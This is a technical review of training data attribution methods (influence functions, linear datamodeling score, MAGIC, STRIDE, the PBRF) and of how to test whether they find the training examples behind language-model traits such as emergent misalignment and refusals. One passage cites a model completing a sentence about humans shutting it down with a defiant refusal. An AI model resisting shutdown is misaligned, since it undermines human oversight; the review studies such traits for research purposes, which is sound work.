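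**Training on slices of the ranking.** Removing the top and bottom fifths tests only the extremes. The results could be the same if the dataset had a few strong promoters of the trait, a few examples that counteract it, and a large middle where all examples have equal influence. Training a separate model on each successive tenth of the ranking tests whether the score also orders the middle correctly. When Paulo and colleagues did this, misalignment rose with predicted influence across the whole range, although not at every step.

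When removing the top-ranked examples doesn't reduce the trait, the cause may be the selector, the retraining code or the evaluation. A positive control repeats the experiment on a dataset where the responsible examples are known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless dialogues, then removed the 6,000 examples each selector chose. As an oracle, they also used the source labels to remove exactly the risky advice.

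| Selector | Risky-advice examples among the 6,000 removed | Misalignment after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None (full data) | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Oracle | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The oracle shows how much a perfect selector could achieve. If the model had stayed misaligned after retraining without the examples the oracle picked, no ranking of the data could have passed the test. The judge matched the oracle, so retraining and evaluation both worked. But this control is much easier than the usual problem. Half of the data was harmful, and a reader could recognize most of the harmful examples, so success here does not show that a selector can find the sources of a trait spread thinly over ordinary dialogues.

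**General ability.** A model that can't hold a conversation will rarely tell users that their feelings are valid, so a damaged model can look like a successful removal. In one of Rosser and Lee's experiments, deleting the examples that a probe ranked highest sharply reduced the model's habit of citing ethical frameworks. But the model also scored like the checkpoint before fine-tuning on every other behavior, so it had trained badly rather than specifically lost the trait. Rosser and Lee also had a judge rate whether each answer was a usable reply from an assistant. The starting checkpoint passed 14.5% of the time and the fine-tuned model 49%, and models with lower trait scores often scored lower on this test too.

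### How large a change can the test detect?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for the noise in a measured rate. A rate $p$ from $n$ independent completions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 2.4 percentage points for a trait rate of 45% measured on 440 completions (ten for each of 44 prompts). Squared standard errors add for independent measurements, so the difference between two such rates from different models has a standard error of $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 3.4$ points.

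Suppose the rate falls from 45% to 40%, about what Paulo and colleagues found after removing the top fifth of the career advice. With one model per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is $5 \pm 1.96 \times 3.4$, or −1.7 to 11.7 points, which includes zero. If the true drop were 5 points, the measured difference would be significant only about a third of the time. With twelve models per condition, the standard error falls to $3.4/\sqrt{12} \approx 1$ point, so a 5-point drop is about five times the standard error.

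That figure covers only the sampling of completions. If the underlying trait rate also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the standard error of the difference becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma^2 + 2.4^2)}{12}}.$$

For $\sigma = 4$, this is 1.9 points, nearly double the earlier figure. Getting it below 1.6 would take more training runs, not just more completions sampled from the same models.

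The formula also treats the 440 completions as independent, but they come in groups of ten answers to the same prompt, and some prompts draw misaligned answers far more often than others. Miller considers questions whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12 between questions and an average variance of 1/6 between answers to the same question. With these variances, the standard error is $\sqrt{(1/6)/440}$, or 1.9 points, if the 44 prompts are the only ones that matter. If they are a sample of all the prompts users might write, it is $\sqrt{(1/12 + 1/60)/44}$, or 4.8 points. The simple formula gives 2.4 points, which is too high for the first case and too low for the second.

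Giving every model the same prompts removes much of this error from a comparison, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends analyzing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. The remaining error comes from prompts on which the removal had an unusually large or small effect. More training runs cannot reduce it, because every model answers the same 44 prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles grouped prompts by resampling whole questions, and it cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

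The same paper keeps two other safeguards from earlier work. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. There is no true difference between them, so a pipeline that keeps finding one is underestimating its noise. The other is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as none, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. This test is useful when removing examples seems to have no effect. In the example above, the single pair of runs could not rule out a drop of 11 points, so a non-significant result would be very weak evidence that removal had no effect.

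A study of seven traits and four selectors makes 28 comparisons, so one or two would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no selector worked.

### Finding planted examples is weaker evidence

Retraining takes so much compute that many researchers test selectors by retrieval instead. Li, Zhao and colleagues, for example, checked whether RepT ranked planted harmful examples highly. Precision is the share of selected examples that are planted, and recall is the share of planted examples that the selector finds. AUC is the probability that a random planted example outranks a random ordinary one, so a random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

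Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Attribution methods performed substantially worse in a harder version that added safe examples resembling the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also builds its benchmark around known sources, because retraining large models takes too much compute, and found that existing methods performed worse with repetition and with distracting examples. Tests like these can expose a selector that relies on superficial similarity.

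Tests that use planted examples can't show how much each example matters, because every planted example carries the same label. Suppose a dataset contains 100 planted examples and only ten of them produce the trait. A selector that ranks all 100 first, in random order, gets a perfect AUC, but deleting its top ten would remove only about one of the examples that matter. Another selector that ranks those ten first and the other 90 low gets a poor AUC, even though deleting its top ten would remove every example that matters.

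Paulo and colleagues found a smaller case of this when they trained a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice. The safety classifier WildGuard identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. At the two ends of the rankings, 100% of WildGuard's examples had the right label, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's. Yet retraining without EK-FAC's top-ranked fifth of the data left slightly less misalignment than retraining without WildGuard's. The difference was small, but judging by a retrieval test, WildGuard should have done clearly better.

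Bouadi and colleagues trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks and recorded how they generated each one, including whether it contained a "shortcut", a misleading correlation. For behavior on data with shortcuts, TracIn's top 5% contained shortcut tasks at 1.81 times their usual frequency, against 1.60 for an influence function. They then removed only shortcut tasks, comparing each method's top choices with random ones. Removing the influence function's choices lowered AUC on 22 real datasets by 0.030 more than random removal did, compared with 0.023 for TracIn's. The gap between the methods is small enough to be partly noise, but the reversal in their order still illustrates the researchers' point that a record of where an example came from doesn't establish what it caused.

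Rosser and Lee's positive control contains a larger reversal. EK-FAC removed 191 more risky-advice examples than the method based on activation differences but left twice as much misalignment. Each rate comes from 800 completions, so sampling alone can't explain a gap of 6 points, although variation between training runs might. Recall is more informative when it is close to 100%. The judge found 97% of the risky advice, and the oracle had already shown that this advice was responsible for the misalignment, so removing nearly all of it was bound to work. For most traits, no label identifies the responsible data, so recall can't be calculated.

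### What each kind of retraining can establish

Leave-one-out retraining measures the quantity that a single influence score is supposed to predict, but it takes a lot of compute even for tiny models. To measure the effects of 50 deletions, *LoRIF* trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on only 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full data and one for each deletion, a total of 2,550 training runs. The paper's influence scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

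Leave-one-out results also understate the importance of redundant data. If two people contribute identical examples and either set is enough to produce a trait, deleting one set changes nothing, so both contributors get a score of zero. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the gain from adding a contributor's data over all the combinations of other contributors already present. In this example, whichever set is added first produces the whole trait and the other adds nothing, so each contributor gets half the credit. An exact calculation for $n$ contributors needs $2^n$ trained models, so Lin and colleagues approximate it by sampling combinations and briefly fine-tuning a smaller, pruned model on each.

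Retraining without the top-ranked examples tests whether they are necessary as a group, given the rest of the dataset. If the trait falls further than it does when random examples are removed, the group supplied something that the remaining data could not fully replace, but the result doesn't show which examples in the group were responsible. A null result is harder to interpret because the remaining examples may be enough to produce the trait.

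Keep-only tests train a model on just a selected slice of the data to measure whether that slice is enough to produce the trait. Many different slices can be enough. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on a random 5% of the bad advice, the models became about as misaligned as those trained on all of it. The top slice should therefore be compared with a random slice of the same size, as in removal tests. A weak result may also mean that the model learned less overall. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave less bad advice within the original field, at a rate of just under 80% compared with about 95%.

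Add-back tests start with data that doesn't produce the trait and add the high-scoring examples. Rosser and Lee found that a model fine-tuned only on coding problems did not learn to refuse harmful requests, but refusals returned when they added the quarter of the full dataset that their judge or probe ranked highest for refusal. Together with a successful removal, this is good evidence that the examples cause the trait. However, they added more than 6,000 of the 25,000 documents, and ordinary chat data might also bring back some refusals, so the matching control would add the same number of documents at random.

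All four tests change which examples the model sees. Luo and colleagues instead selected one set of 1,600 from 64,000 SFT examples and varied what they did to it. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight in the loss, replaced each response with a refusal, or replaced it with a compliant answer, keeping the data order the same throughout. If deleting the examples has little effect on a trait but rewriting them has a large one, the model learns readily from the selected examples, even though their original responses contributed little to the trait.

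## What does the linear datamodeling score measure?

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well all of an attribution method's scores together predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data, whereas removing the top-ranked examples tests only one end of the ranking. Researchers now use LDS as the standard measure of an attribution method's accuracy, so most claims that one method beats another depend on it.

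### From datamodels to the LDS

The idea comes from Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, who treated training itself as a function that one can learn. The input is a vector of ones and zeros that records which examples are in the training set, and the output is what the trained model does on one fixed test input. They approximated this function with a linear one:

$$g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i.$$

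Each weight $\theta_i$ is the fixed amount that including example $i$ adds to the output. To fit the weights for CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, they trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a different random half of the images. For each target image they recorded the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then regressed the margins on the vectors, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They used the margin rather than whether the classifier was right because a right-or-wrong record ignores the model's confidence and suits linear regression badly. A record of whether a reply shows a trait has the same problems.

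The predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99 on new random subsets. The weights also helped identify which training images to remove to change a prediction. For about half of the test images, deleting fewer than 200 chosen training images made the classifier mislabel the test image. But this approach is practical only because each classifier took 17 seconds to train.

Park and colleagues, who developed TRAK, turned the fitting procedure into a test. They take the scores $\tau_i$ from any attribution method and use them in place of the fitted weights. One draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each containing the same fraction of the training data, trains a model on each, and records its output $f(S_j)$ on a test example. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it, and the LDS is the correlation between predictions and outputs:

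$$g(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i, \qquad \mathrm{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(S_j)\}, \{g(S_j)\}\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the data, averaged the outputs of five models trained on each half, and averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples. They call datamodels an "oracle" for this test, since the regression fits its weights to the same quantity that the test measures.

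### A worked example

Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores 4, 2, 1 and −3. Training on each of the six subsets of two examples gives the outputs below.

| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Rank | Observed output | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 6 | 1 | 0.61 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 2 | 0.66 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 3 | 0.35 | 4 |
| {1, 4} | 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 3 |
| {2, 4} | −1 | 5 | 0.28 | 6 |
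| {3, 4} | −2 | 6 | 0.30 | 5 |

Every rank is off by one place, so the squared differences add up to 6, and Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6\,(6^2 - 1)} \approx 0.83.$$

Multiplying all four scores by 1,000 leaves the LDS at 0.83, because the order of the predictions stays the same. Adding 10 to each score also leaves it unchanged, because every subset has two examples and so every prediction rises by 20. But the score of example 4 changes from −3 to 7, so its estimated effect is now to raise the output instead of lowering it. With subsets of a fixed size, the LDS therefore cannot be used to check the size of the scores or the boundary between examples that promote a behavior and examples that suppress it.

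### MAGIC

The highest reported values come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which computes the influence function exactly instead of approximating it from the curvature at the end of training. Each training example's loss has a weight, normally 1. Each training step turns the current parameters and a batch of examples into new parameters. If all the steps are differentiable, one can apply the chain rule backward from the final output through the whole run, adding up how much each example's weight mattered at every step where the example appeared. This gives the derivative of the output with respect to every weight. The predicted effect of deleting a set of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives.

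Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the randomness of training, so every retrained model starts from the same initial parameters and sees the data in the same order. The models then differ only because of their training data. When they deleted a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the best existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA on instruction data, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance.

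The LDS falls when more data is removed, because a derivative describes only small changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reports an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 at both levels.

MAGIC needs a backward pass through the whole training run for each output, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Explaining thousands of separate predictions therefore takes a lot of compute, but explaining a trait takes much less. Chen and colleagues point out that a single pass can handle any weighted sum of outputs, so one pass is enough for the average log-likelihood of many responses that show a trait. MAGIC also requires a record of the training run, and the training has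 to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of the training examples must not change the derivatives much. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training recipes are not smooth without modification.

### Subset methods and STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses the regression behind datamodels but replaces the retrained models with approximations that take less compute. It draws up to 1,000 subsets of the training data. For each subset, it learns a small low-rank adjustment to the activations of a frozen model, trained to improve the model's predictions on that subset while changing its other predictions little. For a new test text, it measures how much each adjustment lowers the loss, then solves for the example weights that best explain these measurements. Because there are far more examples (11.4 million in the largest experiment) than measurements,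 the solution depends on assuming that only a few examples matter, perhaps 50. That may be true for a memorized sentence, but it is doubtful for a trait that thousands of dialogues could each strengthen a little.

STRIDE had the highest LDS of the pretraining methods compared in its paper. It scored between 0.158 and 0.179 on four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, tested on 256 subsets. AirRep, which learns text representations for attribution, scored 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models and was too slow for the largest. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ranks. In fine-tuning experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, STRIDE scored higher than AirRep on two datasets and lower on the other two.

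Dagli and colleagues also apply STRIDE to single completions. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model continued a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with a defiant refusal. According to STRIDE, the most influential training text was advice to federal contractors about a US government shutdown. The attribution may be correct, since the model could have learned from the advice how to continue a word that both texts share. But Dagli and colleagues did not delete the advice and retrain the model to check, and the LDS values, which come from much smaller models, are too low to show that a single attribution is correct.

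### Reported values

In *Bergson*, Quirke and colleagues compare several methods on GPT-2 small fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, averaging the LDS over 50 test passages. MAGIC scored far higher than the others, including SOURCE, which approximates the backward pass by dividing training into a few segments. EK-FAC scored 0.257, but in a similar setting, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) report 0.464 for it in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They averaged the scores from ten models and the outputs of five training runs per subset, while Quirke and colleagues followed the setup of Ilyas and Engstrom. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports only 0.11 for a 14-million-parameter model, the best result of a wide search over settings.

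| Method | Model and data | Random subsets | LDS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK (100 models) | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 100, each half of the data | 0.355 | Park and colleagues |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 300, each missing 1% | 0.91 | Chen and colleagues |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 300, each missing 5% | 0.78 | Chen and colleagues |
| MAGIC | 92M language model, short stories | 300, each missing 5% | 0.996 | Chen and colleagues |
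| MAGIC | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 400 | 0.983 | Quirke and colleagues |
| SOURCE | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 400 | 0.387 | Quirke and colleagues |
| EK-FAC | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 400 | 0.257 | Quirke and colleagues |
| TrackStar | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 400 | 0.184 | Quirke and colleagues |
| EK-FAC (10 models) | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 400, each half of the data | 0.464 | Vary and colleagues |
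| STRIDE | 286M to 1.38B language models, pretraining | 256 | 0.158–0.179 | Dagli and colleagues |
| STRIDE | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Alpaca instructions | 100 | 0.243 | Dagli and colleagues |
| AirRep | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, SafeRLHF | 5 | 0.461 | Dagli and colleagues |

Values from different rows are only loosely comparable because they depend on the fraction of data removed, the number of training runs per subset and the treatment of randomness.

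### Training randomness caps the score

No attribution method can predict the part of a model's output that comes from the random order of the data or the random initial parameters. This puts a ceiling on the LDS, and Vary and colleagues show how to calculate it. Let $F(S)$ be the expected output after training on subset $S$, and let $\sigma_F^2$ be its variance across subsets. Each training run adds random noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Averaging $R$ runs per subset reduces the noise variance to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 / R$. The noise is unrelated to the scores, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs, but it does make the outputs vary more, which lowers the correlation:

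$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation the scores would have with noise-free outputs. The formula is for the Pearson correlation, but Spearman's is usually close to it. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the ceiling for a perfect method. The table uses the noise ratios that Vary and colleagues measured on random halves of three datasets.

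| Model and data | Noise ratio $\lambda$ | Ceiling with one run per subset | Ceiling with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, question answering (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Noise explains only part of the low scores. TRAK's score of 0.355 on CIFAR-10 came from five runs per subset, so without noise it would be about 0.355 / 0.77 = 0.46. The same correction raises the EK-FAC score on GPT-2 only from 0.464 to 0.48.

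Averaging over more seeds per subset raises the highest attainable score, but a fixed training budget then covers fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues therefore train as few as two models per subset, estimate the noise variance from the differences between them, and correct for it. They obtained the standard five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer training runs.

Using few subsets also biases the LDS toward zero. If the true value is 0.4 and the data is roughly normal, the average measured value is about 0.34 with five subsets and nearly 0.40 with 100. Averaging over many test examples does not remove this bias. Dagli and colleagues used only five subsets for their SafeRLHF results, so the scores are probably too low on average. They are also very noisy, because all 500 test examples depend on the same few subsets.

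MAGIC avoids the ceiling by fixing the randomness, but it predicts how one particular run would have gone with different data. A developer who filters the data and trains again with a new seed needs to know the average outcome over runs. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds to estimate this average.

### Why the LDS is hard to use for traits

These studies computed the LDS for the loss or the margin on individual test examples, and none computed it for a trait. When Quirke and colleagues discuss emergent misalignment as a use for their library, they cite filtering the data and retraining as the validation.

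The main obstacle is that removing random data may hardly change a trait. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 training examples promote a trait, and that each adds 0.02 percentage points to its rate. Deleting all 1,000 lowers the rate by 20 points. But a random half of the data contains 500 of them, give or take 15, so the rate varies between random halves by only about 0.3 points. With the 2.4-point standard error of 440 completions, the noise ratio is $(2.4 / 0.3)^2 = 64$, and even perfect scores would get an LDS of only 0.12 with one model per subset, or 0.27 with five. Raising this ceiling to 0.9 would take about 270 models per subset. Sampling 100 times as many completions from each model would raise the one-model ceiling to 0.78, but only if training runs did not also differ by chance.

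Real traits may vary even less. In the experiments of Paulo and colleagues, a random 5% of the bad advice had about the same effect as all of it, so training on random halves should produce very similar models.

A trait is also a single target, so it gives only one correlation, while published LDS values are more stable because they average over hundreds or thousands of test examples. With 100 subsets, the correlation between unrelated lists has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an LDS of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Training twelve models per subset, as Paulo and colleagues did for each altered dataset, would take 1,200 runs. Comparing the removal of top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random training data would take 36 runs.

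Chen and colleagues show that, if the examples' effects are additive, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) is roughly the correlation between estimated and true influence across the whole training set. A method can therefore score well while missing the examples that matter most. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 examples have an influence of 3 on the trait, and the other 9,950 have influences of 0.5 or −0.5 in equal numbers. A method that estimates the 9,950 exactly but gives the 50 strongest a score of zero has a correlation of 0.92 with the true influences. Deleting its 50 top-ranked examples would remove a total influence of 25, whereas deleting the 50 strongest would remove 150.

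Methods with a high LDS have also done well in some targeted tests. In experiments by Park and colleagues, TRAK had a much higher LDS than TracIn. They also tested both methods on a model that matches images with captions, deleting the 400 training pairs that each method ranked highest for a target pair. Retraining without TRAK's choices lowered the similarity between the target image and its caption by 0.36, while retraining without TracIn's did not change it significantly. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on biosecurity text and scored the training tokens with MAGIC. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The first experiment measured a specific association and the second a test loss, which are both easier targets than a trait.

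**Size.** Someone deciding whether to filter a dataset wants to know if the trait will fall from 45% to 40% or to 5%, and a rank correlation doesn't show this. MAGIC's predictions were close to the true losses, but those of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot. Chen and colleagues found that a method that estimates sizes more accurately can have a lower LDS. They approximated MAGIC's scores for 500 test images with only 100 backward passes, using two procedures. One recovered the scores with a relative error of 0.16 and had an LDS of 0.34. The other had a relative error of 0.78 but an LDS of 0.45. The error depends mostly on the images with the largest influences, while the LDS counts every image equally.

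Summing scores assumes that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set, which fails when examples repeat or complete one another. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by assuming this for groups of examples. They replaced the linear datamodel with a sum of products, in which a group's effect can depend on which other groups are present. On a reasoning task designed to contain strong interactions, with 24 groups, some of them interchangeable, the linear model had a normalized squared error of 0.669 on unseen subsets, against 0.071 for the best nonlinear model. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on facts about sport and music, the linear model explained 58% of the variance and a single nonlinear model explained 67%. The 58% corresponds to a correlation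 of about 0.76, so additive scores would fall well short of 1 on this task even without training noise.

Sampling whole groups of examples can also reduce the noise problem. If all 1,000 examples that promote the trait came from a single data source out of ten, a random half of the sources would contain either all of them or none. The rate would vary between subsets by about 10 points instead of 0.3, and the ceiling with one model per subset would rise from 0.12 to 0.97. This LDS would test only the scores of whole sources, not the ranking of examples within them. If the examples were spread evenly over the ten sources, the rate would hardly vary and the ceiling would be low again.

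## Do influence functions predict what retraining does to a neural network?

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training reaches a unique minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks. Researchers disagreed for years about how much this matters, partly because "retraining without an example" can mean several different procedures.

### Early agreement and early failures

Koh and Liang first tested a model that meets the assumptions, a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They took a test image that the model misclassified, found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the images. It had not converged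 after 500,000 steps, so they added damping to the Hessian. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by deleting each image and training the existing network for another 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from random weights.

In the same paper, Koh and Liang tested a model whose loss has a kink, where second derivatives carry no useful information. The influence function greatly overestimated the effects of deletion. When they computed influence on a smooth approximation of the loss, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the original loss. This is mildly encouraging for traits, since a trait rate also needs a smooth stand-in, but a count of sampled replies is much harder to approximate smoothly than a loss with a kink.

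Three years later, Basu, Pope and Feizi extended the test to larger image classifiers in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They began with a network small enough to compute its Hessian exactly, and trained it on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

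They then trained standard architectures on MNIST with weight decay. For each of two test images, they deleted each of the 40 most influential training images and continued training for 6% of the original number of steps.

| Network (MNIST, weight decay) | Rank correlation, test image with highest loss | Rank correlation, test image with median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 |
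| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Depth doesn't fully explain these results. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 reached 0.63 for both test images, and for the highest-loss image it scored higher without weight decay (0.73) than with it. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 deletions, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations fell below 0.15, but this may be due to the retraining. When Basu and colleagues trained the original ImageNet model for two more passes over the full data, without deleting anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The extra training could easily hide the effect of one missing image. Basu and colleagues suggested deleting groups of images to get a reliable answer. Because the cause of the fragility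 was still unclear, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) later reexamined the experiments, including the metrics and procedures used for validation, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gave the most detailed explanation of why influence estimates differ from the results of leave-one-out retraining. They moved from one to the other by changing one thing at a time, which divided the difference into five parts.

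The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting weights (a cold start) and continuing from the trained weights (a warm start). A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how large it can be. Both parameters start at 0. The model fits one training example when $a + b = 2$ and another when $a = 2$, so training on both ends at $a = 2$, $b = 0$. If the second example is deleted, gradient descent from the original starting point raises $a$ and $b$ equally and stops at $a = 1$, $b = 1$, so $a$ is half its earlier value. Continuing from the trained weights changes nothing, because $a + b$ is already 2. The influence function also predicts no change, because the deleted example, which the model fits perfectly, has zero gradient.

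The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding $\lambda$ to the curvature has the same effect as penalizing the parameters for moving away from their trained values. With the paper's $\lambda$ of 0.001, the predicted movement is 99% of its undamped size along a direction with curvature 0.1, but only 9% along a direction with curvature 0.0001.

The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training early. If training continues after an example is deleted, the model also gets better at fitting everything else, as the ImageNet experiment showed. Bae and colleagues consider this effect a nuisance and argue that influence functions are more useful than leave-one-out retraining to the extent that they exclude it.

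Linearization error comes from replacing a curve with its tangent, as in the earlier example of deleting the value 10 from a mean. Solver error comes from computing the inverse Hessian only approximately.

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full dataset and then retrained it 20 times, leaving out a different random example each time. They measured each part as the average distance between the outputs of the two models on either side of it. For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For image classifiers, autoencoders and a two-layer transformer language model, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps made up most of the difference, and linearization and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The non-convergence gap was the largest in the language model, which they trained for only ten passes through the data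 to avoid overfitting.

Deleting larger shares of a small MNIST network's training data sharply increased linearization error, and the warm-start gap grew with it. This matters for testing trait influence because a removal test may delete a fifth of the dataset or more.

### The question that influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions estimate a different quantity well. They named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, converged or not, and let $h_i(\theta)$ be the network's output on training example $i$. The PBRF gives the parameters that result when example $z$ receives extra weight $\epsilon$:

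$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(h_i(\theta), h_i(\theta^s)\big) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

$D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new output has moved from the old one. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output $y$, then

$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s).$$

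For the usual losses, the first term of the PBRF trains the model on the same examples, but with the trained model's own predictions as targets instead of the correct answers. The full objective therefore changes the model's loss on $z$ while penalizing changes to its other predictions and its weights. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ corresponds to deleting $z$.

The formula for influence functions follows directly. At $\theta^s$, the divergence and the penalty both have zero gradient, so $\theta^s$ is the minimum when $\epsilon = 0$, even if the original training had not converged. The second derivative of the divergence terms there is the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$. The same expansion as before then gives

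$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^s),$$

which is the expression that EK-FAC approximates. For this reason, *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence on the PBRF and not as a rough version of the classical one.

For each network trained on MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes under three procedures.

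| Network | Rank correlation with cold-start retraining | With warm-start retraining | With the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, the correlation between two unrelated lists has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so none of the cold-start values differs detectably from zero. They are much lower than the values of Basu and colleagues partly because Bae and colleagues deleted random examples, most of which hardly affect any particular test image, whereas the earlier tests deleted the examples with the highest predicted influence.

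An influence function can match the PBRF without predicting the effect of retraining. In the two-parameter example, the PBRF also stays at $a = 2$, $b = 0$, so the influence function matches it but misses the whole effect of a cold start. The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from the deleted example, and it penalizes changes to that model's predictions. Bae and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't require exact retraining effects. Filtering a dataset to remove a trait does require them, because the developer will retrain from the earlier checkpoint.

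The PBRF has nonetheless become the standard justification for influence functions in neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, introduces it because the original form performs poorly in practice.

### Validation for large language models

When Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions to language models, they checked EK-FAC against the PBRF. They said they didn't check it against retraining because retraining would take too much compute and isn't what influence functions approximate. For small networks, they could minimize the PBRF's objective until it converged, but for an 810-million-parameter language model, they approximated the minimum with many steps of the Adam optimizer.

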